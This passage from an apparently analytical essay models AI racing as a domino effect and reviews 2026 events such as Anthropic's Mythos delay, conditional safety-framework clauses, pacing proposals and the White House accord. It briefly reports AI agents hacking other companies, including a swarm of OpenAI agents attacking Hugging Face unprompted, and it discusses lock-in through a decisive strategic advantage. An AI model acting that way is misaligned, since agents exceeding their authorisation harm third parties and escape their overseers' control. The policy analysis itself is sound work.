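(b + δzA₀) / (1 − δ(1 − z))

The leader crosses now if this is less than 4. How soon it reaches that point depends on what happens to everyone else after the first use. The last three columns show how high y must be before the leader crosses:

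| After the first use | A₀ | Δ | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others copy the capability almost at once | 3.5 | 0.5 | Never | Never | Never |
| Others copy it slowly | 2 | 2 | 44% | 67% | Never |
| The first user's advantage locks in | −2 | 6 | 15% | 22% | 56% |

In the bottom row, a leader with an even chance of staying ahead much prefers an uncrossed threshold (10) to a crossed one (4). But it crosses if it thinks rivals are more than 22% likely to cross in each year they lead. If all the leaders have these values, they all hold back when they trust one another to do so, and all cross when they expect the others to. The users of a dangerous technology described by Pitsuwan faced the same two possibilities.

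Real leaders differ in how much they would gain and lose. Near the tipping point, a slightly more reckless rival can therefore frighten a slightly more cautious leader into crossing it, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race. The multiplier is large near that point and small elsewhere.

AI probably has many such thresholds, which may strengthen the domino effect. Crossing one can make the next easier to reach, for instance if a new model helps to design its replacement. In a forest, by contrast, clearing gets harder as it proceeds, which limits how strongly a party reacts to its successors.

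On the other hand, if safety work catches up, crossing a threshold becomes harmless, so a leader needs to trust its rivals only until then. If leaders expect the wait to end, a few cautious ones might be enough to sustain restraint.

### Capabilities that spread and advantages that lock in

Capabilities spread in several ways. A developer can train its model to imitate the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Thieves can steal a model. A developer can also publish its model, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, which outside programmers have since made available on several of Huawei's chips.

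A leader loses little by letting a rival go first with a capability that will spread anyway, so the multiplier should be small. If the capability is mainly useful for breaking into computers, defenders can also repair some of the flaws it reveals, which weakens the domino effect further.

Restraint may even do more good in AI than in a forest. A follower cannot imitate an AI model it has no access to, so a leader that holds its model back may also slow its successor. In Harstad's model, a party that leaves trees standing does not delay the next party's ability to cut them down.

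A leading laboratory may still release a harmful model because its revenue exceeds its share of the damage, whatever it expects rivals to do. The multiplier is small in that case only because the laboratory would have exploited its lead anyway.

An advantage that becomes permanent is more dangerous. The clearest example is a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney considers this outcome more than 50% likely if one country develops superintelligence alone, while one of his readers puts it below 10%.

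The difference between these two estimates could decide whether there is a domino effect at all. Suppose a leader gets −2 if a rival crosses first and locks in its advantage, and 3.5 if the rival crosses first but the capability spreads. At a 50% chance of lock-in, A₀ averages 0.75. A leader with an even chance of staying ahead then crosses if it thinks that rivals are more than 41% likely to do so. At a 10% chance, A₀ is 2.95 and the leader never crosses. (The calculation keeps the gain from crossing first at 4. If lock-in also raised that gain, the leader would be more willing to cross.)

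Lock-in seems most plausible between states, where leads have also lasted longer. If p is 0.8, the leader in this example would hold back even at a 50% chance of lock-in, but only by a small margin.

Companies could also lock in an advantage by using their best model to speed up their own research. Rivals can imitate a model only if they can query it, so the same model might have a small multiplier if its developer sells it and a large one if its developer keeps it for research. Holding back a release would then be restraint towards the public, but rivals might see it as an attempt to gain a permanent lead.

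### What measurements would show

For AI, as for forests, the hard part is to separate leaders' expectations about successors from their other motives. Different cases would need different data:

| Case | Likely multiplier | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving chips idle | Absent | Whether laboratories run their chips harder when they expect to lose the lead |
| Buying before export controls | Small or negative | Whether orders rise because other buyers are stockpiling, without any news about the rules |
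| Chips that pile up in a pause | Small at first, larger later | How far the largest possible training run exceeds the largest actual one |
| Capabilities that others soon copy | Small | How many months rivals need to catch up, and how much of the leader's extra income is left by then |
| Advantages that lock in | Large if the lead is insecure | How a leader's plans change when it learns something new about a rival's intentions but not about its abilities |

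Of these quantities, the growth in chips and the time rivals need to catch up are the easiest for outsiders to estimate. They help show whether a large multiplier is possible, but not what leaders expect of one another.

Release dates could be more informative. Weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. If a rival credibly promised to hold back a certain kind of model, and other laboratories then waited longer to release theirs, their expectations about the rival would be the likely cause. A researcher would have to rule out other causes, such as new evidence of danger or a shortage of chips to serve customers. They would also need the dates when laboratories finished training their models, including unreleased ones.

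## What AI leaders have done with temporary leads

AI laboratories seldom disclose when they finished training a model, so outsiders usually cannot tell how long it waited for release. Anthropic has done so for Mythos, the model it judged too good at finding software flaws to sell to everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had trained a model of this class by February, according to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The public could not use one until June.

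### Four months with Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave only selected organisations access to the model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that these included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which would use the model to look for flaws in their own products. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to be able to find such flaws soon.

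Anthropic lost sales and time by waiting. Amodei later wrote, in a remark quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also declined to use the flaws itself. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company knew ways into nearly all the world's software, and that people do not often refuse such power. But breaking into other people's computers would have been a crime for a private company, so Anthropic's refusal is less remarkable than a state's would be.

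OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a comparable model with safeguards, in the same month, but it did not pursue every opportunity Anthropic had passed up. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, OpenAI planned to offer a separate cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. On 9 June, Anthropic similarly divided access to its models. According to mythos.one, anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed.

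Anthropic's lead may have been shorter than Amodei suggests. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports Ramez Naam's calculation that Mythos was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models in general ability, although Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the calculation meant much. When Fable 5 went on sale, it led Epoch AI's index by one point.

Anthropic held back even though it expected others to catch up soon, which is the reverse of the domino effect. Waiting was still useful because flaws repaired in the meantime would stay repaired. A party in Harstad's model cannot secure a lasting benefit by waiting, because it cannot stop the next party from cutting the trees it leaves standing.

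### Why Anthropic waited

Big Technology asked in April whether Anthropic's talk of danger was mostly marketing, or a cover for lacking the compute to serve the model to the public. A company that was only short of chips could have sold limited access to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead chose organisations that maintain important software, and when it opened access in June, it kept filters that do little to save chips. A shortage may still have reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up by waiting, because it lacked the chips to serve many customers.

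The announcement was good publicity, and the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned large banks about Mythos. But Mowshowitz argues that a false alarm would soon have backfired, because some of the world's largest technology and security companies were using the model and could see what it did. He contrasts Mythos with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI withheld in 2019 because it was unsure of the effects, and which turned out to be harmless.

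Fear of lawsuits would have led Anthropic to much the same decision as concern for victims. If it had sold a tool it knew could break into every major operating system, it would have been an obvious defendant after an attack. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. All these motives would have given Anthropic a reason to wait whether or not OpenAI did.

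Anthropic has also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). That cost revenue, but it also kept Anthropic's models away from competitors. Its refusal to the Pentagon is harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic rejected contract terms that allowed "any lawful use" and insisted on keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal court issued an injunction against the designation. Agreeing to the terms would have been cheaper and would not have required scarce chips, so principle or reputation seems the likelier reason for refusing.

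### Promises that depend on rivals

The large laboratories publish safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have all contained clauses that make some of these precautions depend on other developers:

| Framework and date | When the clause applies | What the company may then do |
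|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | When another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and urging the US government to regulate |
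| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | When other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When OpenAI confirms that another developer has a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, within limits |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | When Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | Go ahead with development that it would otherwise delay |

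Anthropic widened the exceptions in its Responsible Scaling Policy over time. The 2023 exception concerned a rogue state, the 2024 exception covered any careless competitor, and the 2026 exception requires only that the race be close.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards in response to another developer's weaker ones, a clause absent from its first framework of December 2023. OpenAI may do this only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If every laboratory followed this rule, none could use it to start a downward spiral, because one would first have to lower its safeguards for another reason. But a single reckless laboratory could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

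The clauses also differ in how much they depend on expectations. OpenAI's clause lets it react only to what it has confirmed a rival has already done. Anthropic's 2024 clause also applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold. A company could therefore have lowered its safeguards out of fear of a rival that was itself acting out of fear, which could start a domino effect.

Anthropic's 2026 clause has a different weakness. It requires the company to delay only while it has a significant lead, when restraint is most likely to work because the company can slow down without losing its place. But leads among American companies are so short that the clause will seldom require a delay.

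Anthropic earlier pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches recalls describing this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep. In October the AI policy researcher Nathan Calvin listed nine complaints about the company, according to 凤凰网. They included quiet changes to its safety commitments, its huge orders for compute, and its use of Claude for 26% of its internal research and development.

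### From Davos to a call for pacing

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a joint pause, and he answered "I think so". Amodei said there that a pause "would be better for the world", despite his doubts about enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh report both remarks.

Amodei also published a long essay about the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei ruled out doing much about them on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

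In July, employees of the leading companies addressed the same problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) wrote *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,386 by September, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing tools for a slowdown voluntarily before the government got involved.

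In September, Amodei went further and called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer by helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

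He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow it down, and that the second would need the US government to waive antitrust rules so that competitors could talk.

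Three of Amodei's main rivals supported him within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and that his company would also admit independent evaluators. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path and linked it to Google DeepMind's proposal for a standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but did not name a policy. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

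The same article reports that Altman ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026, calling the idea ill-advised when people were so worried about safety. He may have given up little, because OpenAI's chief financial officer had told employees the month before that a listing might come as early as 2027.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China responded that the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents that September, which Amodei welcomed.

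Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period. The executives may still have been sincere, because companies had begun work on many of the models before September and Amodei had not asked anyone to stop training or releasing them. But his rivals' main concrete promise, to let evaluators in, would not by itself slow training or releases.

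### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then with its progress on security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

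Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. If those figures are right, Anthropic risked much more of its own position than of the country's. OpenAI had already roughly caught up with Anthropic, so the promise to delay only while well ahead would hardly have required this delay.

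Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's delay to training. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. The delay also did not hold up the product Anthropic was selling that quarter, since Fable 5.2 still went on sale ten days before the company listed its shares. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them.

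The delay was probably real. Anthropic had already told investors about it on 26 October, in a document filed before it listed its shares, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. Caution is only one possible reason for the delay. Part of the work went into protecting the model from theft, which also protects Anthropic's lead. Postponing a large training run can also free chips to serve paying customers, although Anthropic has not given that as a reason.

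It is too early to know what rivals will do with the six weeks. They could have read about the delay in October, but Google and OpenAI must have been preparing the models they released in November before then. If a competitor speeds up in response, the effect will probably not appear until the models now in training come out.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only large laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, so these laboratories would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects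 that Amodei writes pages about keeping AI under control but none about the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei's proposals only partly fit this suspicion. A waiting period for frontier models would restrict the leaders first and give followers time to catch up. But he also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and stop rivals from training their models on the output of American ones without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both measures would make it harder to catch up with Anthropic, but a company would also want them if it sincerely believed that it could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed.

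The dispute over legislation is similar. In October, Calvin and other researchers accused Anthropic of supporting a draft federal bill that would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to halt dangerous AI. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. That position would protect incumbents less than the draft bill would, though he may have taken it partly in response to the criticism.

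Others saw the September essay as advertising ahead of Anthropic's listing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster when their heads endorsed pacing. Talk of a dangerous and immensely powerful product may well attract investors. But in its filing for the listing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it relative to competitors.

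In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a real short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision. He adds that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

### The White House accord

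On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed for their companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

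The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team would check those controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the process. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

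These commitments don't limit how fast a company may train models or when it may release them. The signatories give up some money and privacy but not their leads, and because their main American rivals made the same promises, none of them falls behind by keeping its own. Reputation and fear of regulation probably explain the accord better than a wish to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies, and the accord mentions that its measures might later become law. Trump did not present the accord as a truce. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying of the competition with China, "You're going to have a winner and a loser," and adding that there would probably be no second place.

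### Preemption or ordinary competition

The release of GPT-5.5 was not clearly preemptive. OpenAI could win customers by releasing the model and relied on its safeguards to prevent misuse, so it had reason to release it regardless of what it expected Anthropic to do next.

Trump's refusal to slow down comes closer to preemption, because a country that sees no value in coming second has little to gain from letting its rival go first. But he also expects the winner to gain a great deal, so he might well want to race even if China credibly promised to wait. In that case, the United States would not be racing because it feared China.

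The strongest candidate for preemption is the laboratories' decision to keep building more powerful models. Taken literally, Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks at Davos meant that they would prefer to pause and were going ahead because others would. But they risked nothing by saying so, since neither expected to have to pause. A company that paused alone would also have lost customers and staff to its rivals at once, even if no rival ever did anything dangerous with the lead.

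Amodei's November essay makes his motives harder to judge. He now calls stopping or pausing AI development undesirable as well as infeasible, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if those states stopped too, but the other two would remain even if every rival stopped. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would not, Anthropic is building AI mainly because it wants the technology to exist, and trust in its successors would not be enough to make it stop.

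## Payments, shared control and verification as supports for restraint

A leader that distrusts its successors may still hold back if someone pays it to wait, if it will share in a successor's gains, or if it can check what its rivals are doing. Harstad analyzes payment in the most detail. In his model, a donor pays the party in power for each unit of forest it leaves standing, and a farm lobby pays it for each unit it clears.

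### Why the lobby has more influence than the donor

Suppose keeping a unit of forest standing forever is worth 1 to the donor, and turning it into farmland is worth 1 to the lobby. Clearing is permanent, so the lobby has to pay only once and will pay up to 1. The donor can buy only one term at a time, because the next party is free to clear whatever this one leaves. With a discount factor δ of 0.85, one term of standing forest is worth 0.15 to the donor, so it will pay at most 0.15 per term for as long as the unit stands.

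The party now in power is sure of the first payment. The later payments are worth 0.85 today in total, but the party collects them only during the terms it governs. If its retention probability p is 1/7, they add 0.12. The donor's offer is then worth 0.27 to the party, while the lobby's is worth 1.

The lobby therefore has 3.7 times the donor's influence. If clearing becomes slightly more valuable to the lobby, the rate of clearing rises 3.7 times as much as it would fall if conservation became more valuable to the donor by the same amount. When parties clear little forest, the ratio is 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)), with an adjustment if some of the forest grows back:

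| Share of cleared forest that grows back by the next term | p = 0 | p = 1/7 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Half | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(One sentence in Harstad's June 2022 manuscript gives the donor the larger influence, but that is a slip. His formula and his reasoning both favour the lobby.)

A party that is certain to stay in power collects every payment, so the donor and the lobby have equal influence. They also have equal influence if the forest recovers fully, because the lobby then has to pay again every term.

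Insecurity in office thus makes parties clear forest faster and weakens the influence of anyone who would pay them not to. If the donor cares three times as much about the forest as the lobby does, and the stakes then double for both, the best rate of clearing for society falls, but the parties in Harstad's model clear more.

The domino effect can also help the donor, so Harstad concludes that trust in future payments may matter more than current payments. A trusted payment as large as the private premium Δ would reduce the multiplier to zero.

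That trust is hard to maintain when governments change. Norway paid Brazil $1.2 billion for cutting deforestation sharply between 2005 and 2012. In 2019 Norway and Bolsonaro's new government disagreed about how freely Brazil could spend such money. Brazil blocked the fund that received it, and Norway suspended its payments.

### Whom to pay

A donor gets more for its money if the recipient will still be there to benefit later. It can, for example, fund public goods such as clinics. A party would rather have a dollar it can spend as it likes, but it continues to benefit from the clinics after it loses office. At p = 1/7, a donor with a reputation for keeping its promises does better by funding public goods if a dollar spent on them is worth more than 27 cents to the party. At p = 1/2, the threshold is 58 cents.

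The donor can also pay the lobby to stop lobbying. This works better than paying the party if the lobby is more likely than the party to be around later. If the lobby has a 90% chance of being active in any later term, each dollar the donor offers is worth 92 cents to the lobby, compared with 27 cents to the party. Public goods would then be better only if a dollar spent on them were worth more than 92 cents to the party. Harstad notes that Angelsen and colleagues (2018) also found that donors might gain by working with farmers instead of governments.

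Both approaches require a commitment. In any term, cash for the party in power buys more conservation than a clinic does, so the donor is tempted to pay cash now and promise clinics for later. Parties that foresee this will not believe the promise. The lobby faces no such temptation because it never wants to fund public goods. If it funded clinics in return for future clearing, today's party could wait and benefit from them without clearing anything itself.

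### Paying AI leaders to wait

Harstad's asymmetry would matter less for compute than for dangerous capabilities. A government that paid laboratories to leave chips idle could compete on equal terms with their customers, who also have to keep paying for computing time. But to keep anyone from publishing a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, it would have to pay every laboratory able to publish one for as long as the danger lasted, and a single release would undo what all those payments had achieved.

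The danger may not last, though. If safety work had a 50% chance each period of making such a model harmless, the payer would expect to pay for two periods instead of forever. The same calculation used for the forest would then give about 1.6 instead of 3.7.

Harstad's results also suggest that a government might achieve more by contracting with cloud companies than with whichever laboratory is ahead. Laboratories overtake one another within months, or even weeks, while the cloud companies that own the data centres stay in business. The government could also fund defences that benefit every laboratory, such as repairs to widely used software.

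A serious objection is that paying laboratories for restraint rewards them for having something dangerous to withhold. A payer could reduce this problem by paying only for restraint on capabilities that several laboratories are about to reach anyway.

### Sharing what the winner gains

Being overtaken is less frightening if the side that comes second also benefits. Sharing lowers the private premium Δ because the winner keeps less and the loser gets more.

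In the earlier example of a dangerous threshold whose first user locks in an advantage, a leader with an even chance of staying ahead crossed if it thought rivals were more than 22% likely to cross in each year they led. If an agreement transfers 2 units from whoever crosses first to whoever comes second, crossing first is worth 2 instead of 4 and coming second is worth 0 instead of −2, so the difference between them, Δ, falls from 6 to 2. The leader then holds back unless it thinks rivals are more than 89% likely to cross in each year they lead.

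The model of a moratorium by Roussel and colleagues also suggests that paying the loser can support restraint. When the harm from a disaster was three times the value of a safe win, a strong frontrunner paused but the laggard raced. Their formulas imply that the laggard would pause too if the loser received 30% of the value of winning. Between evenly matched states, the same share would make a joint pause stable once the harm from a disaster reached 0.8 times the value of winning, instead of 1.6 times.

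According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), sharing AI resources and technology could attract non-frontier states to a treaty. It might also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

The winner has to pay after it has won, when nobody may be able to force it to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats promises to share benefits as soft commitments, because hard ones are probably technically infeasible. A leader could hand over part of the benefit in advance, but chips or research would help its rival catch up, and if it gave the rival shares in its companies, it could cancel them once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that advanced AI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but that would come too late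 for a state that has to decide now whether to trust its rival.

A state can also make second place less dangerous without the winner's help. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so his plan relies mainly on resilience: stronger cyber defences, dispersed data centres, and preparations for keeping society running through disruption. This protection would survive a change of leader in the rival state. But it only limits the losing state's losses and does not give that state a share of the winner's gains.

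OpenAI once limited what its investors could gain. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 for a share of future profits capped at 100 times its investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI earned enormous profits, which is also when Δ would be most dangerous. In late 2024 new investors put in $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company without caps. OpenAI converted in October 2025, so its need for capital ended the cap without any change of leader.

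### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

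A promise like this raises the leader's retention probability p, because a follower that joins the leader cannot overtake it. In the example of the two laboratories, A waited only if p was above about 0.63. Suppose A has an even chance of staying ahead and B has promised to join A instead of overtaking it. If A sees a 26% chance that B will keep its word, p rises to 0.63. The promise would not restrain OpenAI while OpenAI was ahead.

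OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was cautious enough to deserve its help, at the point when it had the most to lose by saying yes. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but a contract signed in advance could have outside evaluators judge the rival's caution instead.

The promise may no longer stand. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include it. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, whose definition of AGI was still in place in September, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

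The trigger is now just as unclear. On 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and told them he personally thought AGI had arrived. If he is right, no other project can now be about to reach AGI first.

Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI on Epoch AI's index in June and again in November, and OpenAI kept competing both times. OpenAI could fairly have argued that a lead of a few points did not put Anthropic clearly closer to AGI. OpenAI's promise was likely to fail in a close race, because the follower can nearly always believe it is about to catch up.

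### Joint projects and common standards

Rivals could also build advanced AI together. Members of a joint project cannot overtake one another, so within the project p is effectively 1 and Δ is close to zero. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes several proposals, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, illustrates the case for cooperation with a set of payoffs. If neither of two states races, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first put the value of mutual restraint at 3, then raised it to 5 because cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers of AI. At 3, a state whose rival held back would do just as well by racing, so their example favours restraint only if cooperation makes AI safer.

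Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed another route to an international regime in June 2024. He argued that the United States should first build a lead large enough to use part of it for safety work, and then oversee an international system from a position of strength. Much like Katzke and Futerman, Rendall and colleagues object that this risks a Chinese attack and a dictatorship in the United States. The plan also assumed that the American government would want such a system. A new administration has since taken office, and Rendall and colleagues find that it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims.

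A joint project would have some of the same problems. Anyone who seized control of it might face no rival strong enough to resist. Requiring several members to approve each major step would make seizing control harder, though it would also let one member block the rest. A new government in a member country might leave the project and take what its scientists had learned.

Trade rules could discourage a new government from leaving an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a scheme in which a state could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. A government that left would lose markets as well as partners. Other countries would impose this penalty, so it would not depend on the new government's goodwill.

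Companies have so far made more modest proposals for common standards across separate projects. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for shared rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

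Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

Common standards reduce what a company loses by being careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that paced alone gave up twice as much profit growth as one whose rival paced too. But a company that interpreted the standards loosely could still get ahead. OpenAI admits that applying them will take some judgement, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Independent auditors could make those judgements more consistent. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September that companies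 could start without an antitrust exemption or new laws, although they would need governments' help to coordinate internationally.

Shared limits of this kind work better than OpenAI's charter promise when the leader changes, because the same threshold applies to any participant that reaches it. They would not bind a newcomer that had never agreed to them, though a law could do so within one country. At the end of November the limits were still only a proposal.

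### Checks on whoever takes over

When a new government or management takes over at home, it inherits the chips and models, so the rules that come with them matter most. Harstad cites Collier and Hoeffler (2009), who found that electoral competition seems to be bad for resource-rich countries unless they have strong checks and balances. Botswana had such checks, although its government had never lost an election.

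Such checks lower Δ, while a secure hold on power raises p. For AI, lowering Δ seems much safer. Protecting a government from removal might make it more patient, but doing so would be dangerous if that government controlled superintelligence.

Checks also have opponents. Harstad's farm lobby gains from corruption, polarisation and political instability, so it has a reason to encourage them. Elections can also work against checks. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single actor, but acknowledge that the party governing the United States must also consider the next election, which may lead it to favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest.

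When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it removed its cap on profits but accepted one new check, a requirement to consider the interests of society as well as those of its shareholders. A nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of its stock. OpenAI set out the arrangement in a memorandum with California's attorney general, which Delaware's attorney general endorsed.

A new chief executive would inherit these obligations and could not drop them as easily as a promise in a charter. But the board decides how to weigh society's interests against profit, so a board that wanted to exploit a lead could argue that doing so would also benefit society.

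### Verifying compute and training

Verification changes what the leader expects its rivals to do without changing the gains from exploitation. Suppose the leader facing the lock-in threshold believes that rivals are 60% likely to cross in each year they lead. With an even chance of staying ahead, it would cross first, because it tolerates at most a 22% chance of a rival crossing. If inspectors could detect and stop two thirds of attempts, the chance of a successful crossing would fall to 20%, and the leader would hold back. Quick detection also gives rivals less time to cheat unseen.

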